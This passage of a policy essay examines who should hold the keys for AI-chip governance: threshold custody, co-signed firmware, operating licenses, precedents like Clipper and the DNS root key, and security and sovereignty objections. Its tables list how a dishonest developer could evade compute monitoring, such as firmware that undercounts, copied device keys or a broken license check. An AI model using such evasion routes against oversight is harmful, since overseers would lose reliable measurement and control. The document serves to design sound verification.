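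Google would probably say that the bypass was an accident, and the 64 bugs in open security projects would make that plausible. A regulator should not have to disprove this before acting. It could stop accepting reports from the affected chips the day it confirmed the flaw, and decide later whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

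## Dividing the keys among several holders

A regulator can reject reports from a flawed chip only if it controls which reports are treated as valid. Ordinarily, Google has that power, holds the firmware signing key, and makes the final decision on which device keys are genuine. A law or treaty could give each of these powers to someone else, or to several parties who must act together.

### Six ways to hold a key

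The simplest change is to give the keys to a regulator instead of the developer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes this for operating licenses. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the license. If the manufacturer renewed licenses for the chips Google makes and runs itself, Google would be licensing itself.

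An independent custodian could be an audit firm, a bank or an international body, like the third party CSET wants to run the landmark servers. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that formal escrow agents have legal obligations and that everyone involved can see the terms. A custodian is well suited to applying a rule such as "sign the license if the fleet is under its limit", but it can't judge firmware well unless it employs people who can read the code.

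In threshold custody, any *k* of *n* holders must act together. *Resourced Authority* suggests representatives of the people an AI system affects as possible holders, while Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider governments. They describe one version in which a license from any one government is enough, and another that requires licenses from all of them or a majority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favors the first version as a protection against abuse, because the governments could disable someone's chips only if they all agreed. That would protect Google very well but be nearly useless to China, since the United States could keep licensing Google after every other government had refused.

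A fifth arrangement requires both the developer and an outsider to consent, like the second signature on firmware.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describe a milder option for licenses. A small set of the developer's own chips would approve license requests, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier would see every license the developer granted but couldn't refuse any. This would mainly help find hidden data centers, because chips at an undeclared site would also need licenses. Sabotaging the licensing chips could leave the developer without licenses, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

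When a developer runs its own chips, the weak point of this option is the creation of the license key. If Google kept a copy of the key, it could use a laptop to license a hidden site without the verifier noticing.

The table shows what a dishonest developer could still do under each arrangement. Ideally nobody has a copy of a device key, so the second column is about who certifies new device keys as genuine.

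| Holder | Certifying device keys | Signing firmware | Accepting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Certify keys it has copied, then forge reports | Sign firmware that undercounts | Approve the bad firmware's hash, or leave chips off the list |
| Regulator alone | Rig the chip's random number generator, unless the regulator adds randomness | Hide the undercounting in code it submits | Build a chip that miscounts |
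| Independent custodian | The same, or win over the custodian | Submit bad code to a custodian that can't read it | Send false figures that look plausible |
| Any three of five holders | Win over three holders, or two if it is a holder itself | The same, or hide the undercounting from all of them | Win over three holders, or build a chip that miscounts |
| Developer and outsider together | Rig the generator, or leave chips uncertified | Hide the undercounting, or refuse to sign a fix the outsider wants | Build a chip that miscounts |
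| Developer, with the verifier watching | Certify copied keys, which look like any others | Sign bad firmware, which the verifier sees but can't stop | Accept false reports, though the verifier can object |

Moving one power away from Google often achieves little if Google keeps the others. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a licensing design that runs in firmware, so existing chips with common security features could support it within a year. But giving a regulator control of the licenses would do little to constrain Google while Google alone signed the firmware.

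### How several holders sign

The simplest method is to collect separate signatures. In the version that Petrie and Aarne set out in code, the chip stores a list of authorized signers' public keys and the number of signatures it needs. When new firmware arrives, the chip hashes it and checks the signatures one by one. It skips any from a signer who isn't on the list or whose signature it has already counted, and it accepts the firmware once it has enough valid ones. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing one setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

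Threshold signing does the same job with a single public key. It builds on a method of splitting a secret that can be pictured as a line on a graph. If the secret is 7, the line could be *y* = 7 + 4*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder gets the point (1, 11), another (2, 15) and a third (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but a holder with only one point can't tell where the line crosses the axis. For a three-of-five split, five holders each get a point on a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

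In threshold signing, each holder uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that matches the public key. The holders don't pool their shares, because that would briefly put the whole key on one machine, and whoever ran that machine could copy it. They can also create their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere. If Google instead generated the key for its chips and handed out the shares, it could keep the original.

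If the holders jointly produce one ordinary signature, the chip needs very little circuitry to check it. Holders can also leave or join without any change to the chips. But the joint signature usually doesn't show which holders made it, which would be a drawback in an investigation. Having each holder sign separately leaves a record of who approved what.

### The odds with five holders

In a hypothetical scheme with five holders, each has a 5% chance of being compromised over the life of the agreement and a 10% chance of being unavailable when someone needs its signature. A compromised holder signs something it shouldn't because of theft, bribery or pressure.

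If any three of the five holders can sign, misuse requires at least three compromised holders. There are ten ways to pick three of them, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. The same calculation with 10% in place of 5% gives the chance that three or more are unavailable, which would leave too few to sign.

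| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With a single holder, the chance of misuse would be 5% and the chance that the holder is unavailable would be 10%. Requiring any three of five holders makes both problems much less likely. Requiring all five almost eliminates misuse, but at least one holder is missing 41% of the time.

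How much a missing signature matters depends on what the signature is for. If the holders started renewing a license a week before it expired and tried once a day, even five-of-five would fail on all seven days only about 0.2% of the time, assuming each day's absences were independent. An urgent security fix can't wait a week, so firmware probably needs a lower threshold than licenses do, or provisional approval by one holder on call.

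Waiting is unlikely to help when a key holder deliberately refuses to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a scheme in which every approver must sign new firmware and each version expires after, for example, three months. One approver could then shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. To prevent this, the scheme could let a majority of approvers extend the life of the current version.

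Extensions create a new way to cheat. A few approvers could agree to stricter firmware in public, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and keep using it in some of their data centers. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but lets a smaller group block one. Chips could report which version they run, though a state might claim to have lost the chips that didn't report. The signing devices could also number everything they sign and refuse to approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details. Petrie and colleagues note a related difficulty with licenses, which is that proving nobody issued one is much harder than proving someone did.

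*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control over the start of training runs as speculative, its lowest grade. There is no prototype, and the open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signers and what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

### When holders fail together

The figures in the table assume that holders fail independently. Suppose instead that three of the five holders are in the same country, and its government has a 5% chance of ordering all three to sign. The other two can't reach three signatures without them, so the chance of misuse is 5%, the same as with one holder. If the three also go offline together 10% of the time, requiring three signatures has no advantage over using one holder. Requiring four would reduce the chance of misuse to about 0.5%, because the government would also need a signature from a holder outside the country.

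Shared equipment has a similar effect. If all five holders keep their shares in the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way to open it, the chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

Making Google one of the five also weakens the protection, because a dishonest Google would need only two of the other four holders. The chance that two of those four are compromised is about 1.4%. It would be better to require Google's signature plus signatures from three of five outsiders. Google would again need the cooperation of three other holders, and the outsiders couldn't use the key without Google.

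Shared information is probably the easiest weakness to overlook. If all five holders rely on the same laboratory to read the firmware, and the laboratory misses the line that skips every second hour, all five will sign the firmware even if they are honest. At least three holders should have their own reviewers, so that those who rely on the laboratory are too few to approve the firmware by themselves.

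The 5% is also only an illustration. A developer or state that wants a signature badly enough will pressure the most pliable holders, so the holders' interests matter more than their number. For a treaty between rivals, a three-of-five rule gives little assurance if three holders are allies. Requiring at least one signature from each side could instead give each side a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to insist on a veto anyway, because the others could agree on rules that mainly slowed the chips of a state without one.

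### Clipper's two escrow agents

The US government tried dividing chip keys with the Clipper chip, introduced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorization. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes it as a tamper-resistant encryption module with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own device key, and the government kept a copy of that key in two parts.

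Each part was as long as the whole key. According to the Crypto Museum, the two agencies' parts had to be combined using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. An agency with one part knew nothing about the key and would still have had to try up to 2⁸⁰ possibilities. If each agency had instead kept 40 of the 80 bits, it would have had to guess only the other 40. That is about a trillion possibilities, which a determined government could have searched even then. NIST described recovering both parts as the only known way to obtain a call's encryption key.

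The mathematics was sound, but the two agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, were not very independent. NIST had also published the standard, and both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which wanted to listen in. A president determined to misuse the system could have put pressure on both. If there is a 5% chance that one order makes both agents release their parts of a key, the chance of misuse is at least 5%, compared with 0.25% if each agent had an independent 5% chance of giving in.

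Secrecy also hurt the proposal. When NIST asked for comments, 213 individuals, 19 industry organizations and seven federal organizations objected that the government had proposed the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system, according to the Federal Register. The identity of the escrow agents was a related concern. According to the Crypto Museum, AT&T's TSD-3600 telephone encryptor was the only product that used the chip.

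Clipper needed copies of the device keys because the police had to decrypt calls. A regulator who wants to check a usage report needs only the public key. Storing TPU device keys with escrow agents, however many, would create an unnecessary power to forge reports. Dividing keys makes more sense for those that sign firmware and licenses, since someone has to hold them.

### The internet's root key

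A much more successful example protects the internet's domain names. Computers check that an answer about a web address is genuine by following a chain of signatures up to one key, the root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, keeps this key in hardware security modules in its own secure buildings. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part before the affiliate can use the key. The officers come from separate organizations, and none is affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, which manages the key one step down.

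The officers insert smartcards into the module one at a time, and at least three must stay while it is active. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so protection depends on who has the cards and who is in the room. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter and Lamb, 2010) gives separate roles to the person who runs the ceremony, the people who control the safes, the system administrator, the officers, and witnesses from inside and outside the organization.

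With the odds from the earlier example, three-of-seven gives a 0.4% chance that enough officers are compromised to use the key and a 0.02% chance that too few are available. The rule favors availability, which is sensible for a key the whole internet relies on. A different group of seven outsiders holds shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and recovery takes five of them. If three lost their shares, the other four could not recover the backups, so each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

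The ceremonies take place about every three months, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Each produces signatures for the coming months. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days, so a stolen one soon stops being useful. In an emergency, the operator may produce signatures further ahead and store them if Verisign and both organizations' executives consent.

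A regulator could copy much of this for operating licenses. Five holders could meet once a quarter, check the fleet's total and sign thirteen weekly licenses for each chip. Each chip would need a trustworthy clock to check the licenses' dates, unless it sent its random numbers in advance. An outsider should store the licenses and release one each week, because if Google stored them, it could keep using them after the holders had decided to stop.

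Firmware fits this model less well. The root key signs only a short list of other keys, which a witness can check on a screen. A firmware release can have thousands of changed files, and key holders can't sign a fix before the flaw is found. IANA requires its operator to be able to hold a ceremony within 30 days, which is far too slow for a flaw that exposes customers' data.

The module contains the whole root key, and the officers don't hold pieces of it. The module won't use the key until three cards have been inserted, so the security of the arrangement depends on the module. ICANN's affiliate buys its modules from specialist makers, which is a useful safeguard. If Google ran a similar ceremony with modules of its own design, it might be able to use the key without the officers.

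Changing the root key is slow even though no hardware has to change. The first replacement came after eight years. A second new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026, according to a schedule published by DNS-OARC, a forum for the people who run the system. Four officers attended the 57th ceremony, one more than necessary. One of them wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that they had to plan for emergencies such as withdrawing the new key. A key fixed in an AI chip would be even harder to change, which is another reason to include spare keys from the start.

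### Instruments in another state's building

Unlike root key officers, who don't expect ICANN to cheat, arms inspectors have to plan for a dishonest host while leaving their instruments in its buildings.

In the 1980s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on seismometers to monitor a ban on nuclear tests from inside the Soviet Union. The host had to be able to read everything an instrument sent, to be sure that it wasn't spying, but not to forge any of it. Digital signatures make this possible, because the readings stay legible and only the sealed instrument has the signing key. But if the monitoring side had built the instrument and kept a copy of the key, it could invent an explosion and accuse the host. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia therefore proposed that each party contribute its own signing key, so that nobody could forge a reading alone.

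Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, host states own and operate the monitoring stations. Each station signs its data at the source with a key kept in its equipment, and the treaty organization certifies the matching public key. A host's technicians therefore work beside the equipment that holds the signing key, as Google's do. This is tolerable largely because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so a falsified record from one station would conflict with records from the others. Sensors abroad cannot detect a TPU running in Iowa, so they provide no such check on its records.

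The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps tighter control. Its newer surveillance cameras sign their images inside sealed housings, using keys the plant's operator doesn't have. In the European Union, the agency shares some equipment with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, but each must be able to reach its own conclusions from the data.

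Even good control of the keys doesn't guarantee access to the data. From February 2021, Iran let IAEA cameras continue recording at some sites but kept the recordings. It still hadn't handed them over when it removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. Google could likewise leave a working signing key in every TPU and stop sending reports. An operating license is the best safeguard against this.

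The nuclear cases differ from a self-operated fleet in that Iran did not design the IAEA's cameras, while Google designs the TPU that would hold the key. The precedents therefore support a separate monitoring device, which outsiders can build, more than a key inside the developer's own chip.

### A chip that ignores the signature

Clipper also had a flaw that no escrow agent could have fixed. With each call, the chip sent a short field from which police with both parts of the device key could recover the encryption key. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the field passed a check, but the check was just 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. In 1994 Blaze showed that a computer could keep trying fields until one passed. The call then went ahead with a field that was useless to the police, even though both agents had kept their parts of the key secure.

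An operating license depends on the chip in the same way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides any licensing system into the license, a meter that measures use, and an action that slows the chip down when the license runs out. Dividing the secret key among five holders protects only the license. If the meter counts only every second operation, the chip can do twice the permitted work on a license that all five signed in good faith. If the slowdown fails, the chip keeps running at full speed without a license, so the holders' refusal to sign has no effect.

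Baker and colleagues expect that without a major effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips, features built into AI chips will have unfixable design flaws that let users bypass those features. These flaws would be accidental, but a dishonest designer could add one on purpose and still leave every key with outsiders. Giving outsiders the keys might even make the arrangement look more trustworthy than it was.

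An inspector can test the license check by letting the licenses lapse on a few randomly chosen TPUs in Iowa. If one keeps working at full speed, the check is broken, whoever holds the key. Even if they all stop, a secret signal might still restart them, and the inspector would have to examine the circuit to rule that out.

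## Security and sovereignty objections to outside keyholders

If the license check works, outside keyholders can stop the TPUs in Iowa, even though some of those chips may be serving a hospital or a bank. Critics argue that every key given to an outsider is another secret that someone could steal, lose or misuse.

Nvidia makes the most forceful security objection, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It says that CT scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems all use its chips, and that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main concern is a single point of failure, where one weakness exposes every chip at once. That is a serious worry for a cloud fleet, because millions of people may depend on its chips without knowing it.

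### When a signing key gets out

Attackers have stolen or misused important signing keys several times, with large consequences. The closest precedent for an outside keyholder is DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which could have let someone read the Gmail of people using those addresses. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware security modules, but the intruder could make the modules sign certificates without taking the keys out.

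Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar after its breach, and the company went bankrupt within a month of the news. Dutch government services also relied on its certificates, so Microsoft delayed its own block in the Netherlands by a week to give officials time to replace them. If Google's fleet couldn't run without a regulator's custodian, a breach of that custodian could force a similar choice between continuing to trust compromised keys and shutting down chips.

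In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and get into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let it work on government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier and still didn't know how the hackers got it.

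The same year, a ransomware gang published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The security firm Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 products and, for 116 products, keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot. Boot Guard relies on a hash in the chip's fuses, so MSI could not replace the Boot Guard keys on machines it had already sold.

Microsoft and MSI lost keys to their own products, with no outside keyholder involved. Google already has a firmware signing key, and a thief who stole it could do at least as much damage as one who stole a regulator's key. The added risk from an outside keyholder depends on whether its key works alone. Suppose Google and the outsider each have a 5% chance of losing control of their key, independently of each other. If either key is enough to install firmware, the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%.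 If the chip requires both signatures, the chance is 0.05², or 0.25%. The theft objection is therefore strong against a regulator that could install firmware by itself, but requiring a second signature would make theft less dangerous than it is now.

### Keys that read and keys that stop

The damage also depends on what the key can do. Checking a usage report takes only public keys, which are not secret. A verifier might hold one secret key, for decrypting reports that Google's chips send encrypted.

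| Outsider's key | What a thief could do with it | What happens if the holder is late or loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypts usage reports | Read the reports | The verifier can't read them, but the chips keep running |
| Adds the second signature to firmware | Nothing without Google's signature too | Fixes have to wait, but the chips keep running the old firmware |
| Signs operating licenses | Let chips run without permission | Chips slow or stop as their licenses expire |
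| Signs a shutdown command | Stop every chip that obeys it | The chips keep running |

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies best to the shutdown command. Operating licenses don't need such a command, because a chip stops by itself when its permission runs out. Someone who stole the license key could give Google's chips more permission, so the license would no longer limit computing, but no customer would be taken offline. An attacker could stop the fleet only by keeping new licenses from reaching it, for example by wrecking the issuer's servers.

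A usage meter or location check can work without the power to stop the chips. Without that power, an attack that destroyed the verifier's office wouldn't disrupt service for Google's customers. That is a good reason to begin with keys that only read evidence, even though a regulator would then have to go through the courts to act on it.

Read-only features can still contain bugs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes encryption backdoors, warns that a location check could become an entry point for an attack that disables the chip. A feature that shares firmware with the rest of a TPU carries some risk of such an attack. The risk would be much lower if the feature ran on a separate security processor that could send reports but not control the TPU.

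### Late and faulty approvals

An operating license can cause an outage without any attacker. On December 6, 2018, around 32 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a certificate in Ericsson's network equipment software had expired. The equipment was working, but its software needed a valid certificate, and somebody had forgotten the expiry date.

Google has had a similar failure in its own permission system, Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On June 12, 2025, a policy with blank fields spread through Google's databases worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control. Engineers bypassed the faulty code in about 40 minutes, but one large US region took nearly three hours to recover. Google had written the code, entered the policy and employed the engineers who fixed it. With an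 outside issuer, those engineers would first have had to contact another organization.

Afterwards, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, which means that requests go through if the check breaks. A regulator couldn't accept that for operating licenses, because Google could make the check fail by unplugging a cable. The license has to fail closed eventually, though not immediately.

Suppose each of the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa has a 30-day license. If all the licenses expired on the same day and the issuer's system was down, the whole site would stop. If the expiry dates were spread evenly over the month, a one-day outage would stop about 1,700 chips. If each chip also renewed its license a week before it expired, no outage shorter than a week would stop any of them.

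Because of this safety margin, each chip could keep running for 7 to 30 days after the issuer decided to refuse renewals. That delay is probably acceptable for a training run that takes months, but not for an emergency in which a dangerous model has to be stopped the same day. To stop chips within minutes, an outsider would need a shutdown command, with all the risks Nvidia describes.

Faulty approvals call for a different precaution, which is to release them in stages. Google's bad policy did so much harm because it reached every region at once. An issuer could send each new kind of license to a few hundred chips first and wait a day before sending it to the rest. A firmware co-signer could require the same for updates that weren't urgent.

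### What a usage report gives away

A monthly total for a whole site reveals little, but a verifier might want finer figures to compare with electricity use, and those could be very useful to a rival. A count for each chip every minute would produce 43,200 readings per chip in a 30-day month. Anyone who obtained them could see when Google began a large training run, how many chips it used, and whether the run crashed. Inspectors who read firmware and chip designs would learn even more, and their offices would become an attractive target for spies.

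Location data can be sensitive too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that hackers who broke a location check could find the chips used in military systems and critical infrastructure.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that chip operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which could reveal training schedules. It adds that the companies would keep the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

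The first half of that reply holds for Google, which knows what its own TPUs are doing. The second half reassures chip buyers, but if it were applied to Google's own fleet, Google would decide which evidence the regulator saw, and that would bring back self-attestation. Outsiders can check the company only if it shares some information with them.

The amount of information shared can be small, though. The verifier could take a monthly total for each site and keep the right to examine finer readings there for a few randomly chosen days. Those readings wouldn't need to leave the building. Usage reports also don't need to contain customers' prompts or files, and if each report has a fixed, readable format, Google can check it for anything extra before it goes out. Of the outsiders, the firmware co-signer could most easily harm customers' privacy, by overlooking code that leaks their data, but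 Google would have to sign that code as well.

### What the chip industry says in public and in private

Trade groups have used many of these arguments against the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing into costly, unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. In July 2025, the association, TechNet and other industry groups asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

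The Center for AI Safety Action Fund considers that request a catch-22, because the groups oppose using the technology and then object that nobody has used it at scale. To the complaint that some data centers have no internet connection and couldn't reply to pings, it answers that those sites could comply through audits or company assurances.

Representative Foster, who cosponsors the Act, recalls that Nvidia's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. The account is one politician's memory of a conversation about his own bill, but it is plausible because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

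According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across all its data centers to protect them from theft and other security breaches. If that is right, Google can hardly call location checks infeasible for TPUs, although an outsider would still need a way to confirm the results.

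The Act's supporters have commercial interests as well. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it, according to an NBC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

Even if Nvidia can build the feature, it may be right that doing so would reduce its sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects foreign buyers to consider other suppliers, including Chinese ones, if tracking is added to American chips and slows them down. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would do more harm than the same feature offered commercially, because it would look like Washington was extending its control over American AI technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund instead expects that the United States could allow more exports to its partners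 if it could check that the chips stayed in those countries.

### China and the H20

China objected to even the possibility of such features. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

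By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, with especially strong warnings about government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Washington had recently reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China.

Transformer reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced two months earlier, appears to have fueled China's concerns. But China was also trying to build up its own chip industry, and the warnings helped domestic suppliers whether or not officials believed the backdoor existed. The episode is better evidence that governments will use such fears than that they will refuse every chip with a governance feature.

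Nvidia couldn't prove its denial, so Beijing had to take the company's word for what was in the chip, just as a verifier would have to take Google's word about TPUs. A security block with a published design, which Chinese inspectors could compare with the finished chip, would have given them better evidence than an emailed statement. They would still have had reason to worry about the rest of the chip, but the inspections that make a governance feature credible can also help a seller show that it hasn't hidden a kill switch.

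For the TPUs in Iowa, the United States would be the host and China would want to query the chips. US officials would presumably object much as Beijing did. A treaty could let each side read usage totals from the other's fleet without letting either stop the other's chips. The totals would still reveal how much computing each side had, but both would have agreed to disclose that.

### How far the Act rules out a kill switch

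Supporters of the Chip Security Act often answer the sovereignty objection by citing a clause in the bill. In Huizenga's version, nothing may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.

The Act's clause on such mechanisms is not the plain prohibition a cautious foreign buyer would want, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act explicitly forbids them. The list containing that clause also protects Commerce's other export control powers. Commerce could also require enhanced mechanisms for exported chips after later yearly assessments, which would cover ways to prevent unauthorized use.

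The buyer could also point to Foster's plan, reported by Newsroom America, to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. Foster had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up at all. A country that accepts a location check this year therefore has some reason to expect a later request for a feature that can stop the chip from running.

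Separating the keys helps only if the separation lasts. When a feature is in firmware, an update can turn a meter into a license check, so the host country could ask to be a required signer, which would let it refuse any update that added a way to stop the chip. Alternatively, the designer could put the meter in fixed circuitry with no connection that could slow the chip down, and the host's inspectors could confirm this before the chips were installed. Either way, the host's protection wouldn't depend on American lawmakers keeping their promises.

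### European keyholders for Google's cloud

Some European customers of Google's cloud already have a local company control their encryption keys, mostly because they worry that a US court or agency could order Google to hand over their data. In 2021, Google and T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, announced a service for Germany in which T-Systems would manage encryption keys and user identities.

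External key management typically works in two layers. Google encrypts each piece of stored data with a data key, then has the data key encrypted under a second key that the local company keeps outside Google's systems. When a program needs the data, Google sends the encrypted data key to the local company's server, along with a reason for the request, such as a customer opening a file or Google answering a legal demand. The server either decrypts and returns the data key or refuses the request. If the server is down, the customer can't read the data.

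Google therefore sells an ordinary commercial product in which another company's key can interrupt work in Google's data centers. It leaves customers to weigh the risk of outages against the extra protection, and some choose the protection. This weakens any claim that outside custody is incompatible with running a cloud.

These keys, however, control stored data, not the chips. If T-Systems refused a request, one customer's file would stay unreadable while the processors kept doing other work. The keyholder also relies on Google to state the reason for a request, so a dishonest Google could present its own request as a customer's. Once the server returns the data key, the data is readable inside Google's machine, beyond the keyholder's control. A regulator with a similar key could not use it to tell whether a TPU had run for 612 hours or 306.

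France has gone further with S3NS, a company that Google set up with Thales, the defense and technology group that controls it. S3NS runs a separate version of Google's cloud in French data centers with its own staff. It quarantines Google's software updates and checks them before installing them. The French cybersecurity agency approved the service for sensitive data in December 2025. Under the agency's rules, a single shareholder from outside the EU may own at most 24% of an approved provider, and all such shareholders together at most 39%.

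The quarantine is a useful precedent for a second signature on firmware, because Google has agreed to let another company delay its updates. The ownership limits would also be worth copying for any custodian of TPU keys. But S3NS is looking for threats to its customers, and it has no reason to search for a meter that undercounts Google's computing. It also needs Google to write the updates. If the US government ordered Google to stop supplying them, S3NS could keep its machines running for a while, but they would become less secure as flaws went unfixed.

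In both countries, the local company protects customers who have chosen to pay for it, and Google gains business by cooperating. Neither arrangement covers the machines on which Google trains Gemini. An outside keyholder for those machines would be checking Google's own work, and Google would lose no customers by refusing to accept one.

### A shutdown without a chip key

A government with the power to stop computing can also misuse that power for political ends. It might threaten to withhold licenses from a company that criticized it, or from an ally during a trade dispute. Events in June 2026 made that fear more concrete.

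On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes this as the first time export controls were enforced against a live AI model.

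Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Commerce partly relented on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

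The government did not need a chip key to do this. It sent an order to a company within its reach, and the company switched the models off even though the order's legal basis was uncertain. The uncertainty arose partly because frontier models usually stay on servers in the United States. Tech Policy Press points out that foreign customers can use a model's capabilities but never possess the model.

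A chip key would add little to the US government's power over Google's chips in Iowa. It would help the government more with chips that have left the country, where an order might be ignored. It would also add more to the power of foreign governments, which have no direct authority over Google in the United States. A treaty body with the license key could stop American chips over which no foreign court has authority.

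Chip keys could still make political misuse easier. Anthropic's staff had to read the June order and carry it out, and the company could dispute it in public while it did so. An issuer could silently let licenses expire without the cooperation of anyone at the company. The licensing agreement should therefore require published reasons for a refusal, advance notice and a quick appeal. A chip-level stop would also be hard to target. Commerce wanted to exclude foreign nationals and ended up cutting off everyone, and identifying users would be even harder from a TPU than it was for Anthropic.

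Spreading the license key among several countries would stop any one of them from using it alone, but it wouldn't protect customers from an order like the one in June. Google would still have to obey a lawful instruction to switch off a service, even if all five keyholders had renewed every license. An industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that customers would be slower to commit to American products if they believed Washington could disable AI abroad. Those customers have more to fear from such an order than from an outsider who can only read how many hours the chips have run.

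## Monitoring the data center instead of the chip

Off-chip monitoring lets an outsider tell how hard the TPUs in Iowa are working without relying on the chips themselves. The chips get their electricity through cables, and a large training run sends data between thousands of them over more cables. The outsider attaches its own devices to those cables. A meter on the site's power supply would give the same reading even if Google had copied every device key and hidden a bypass in every TPU.

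Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of off-chip device: network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Some versions of both could work with chips already installed. Measuring power is simpler than intercepting data.

### An energy account for one site

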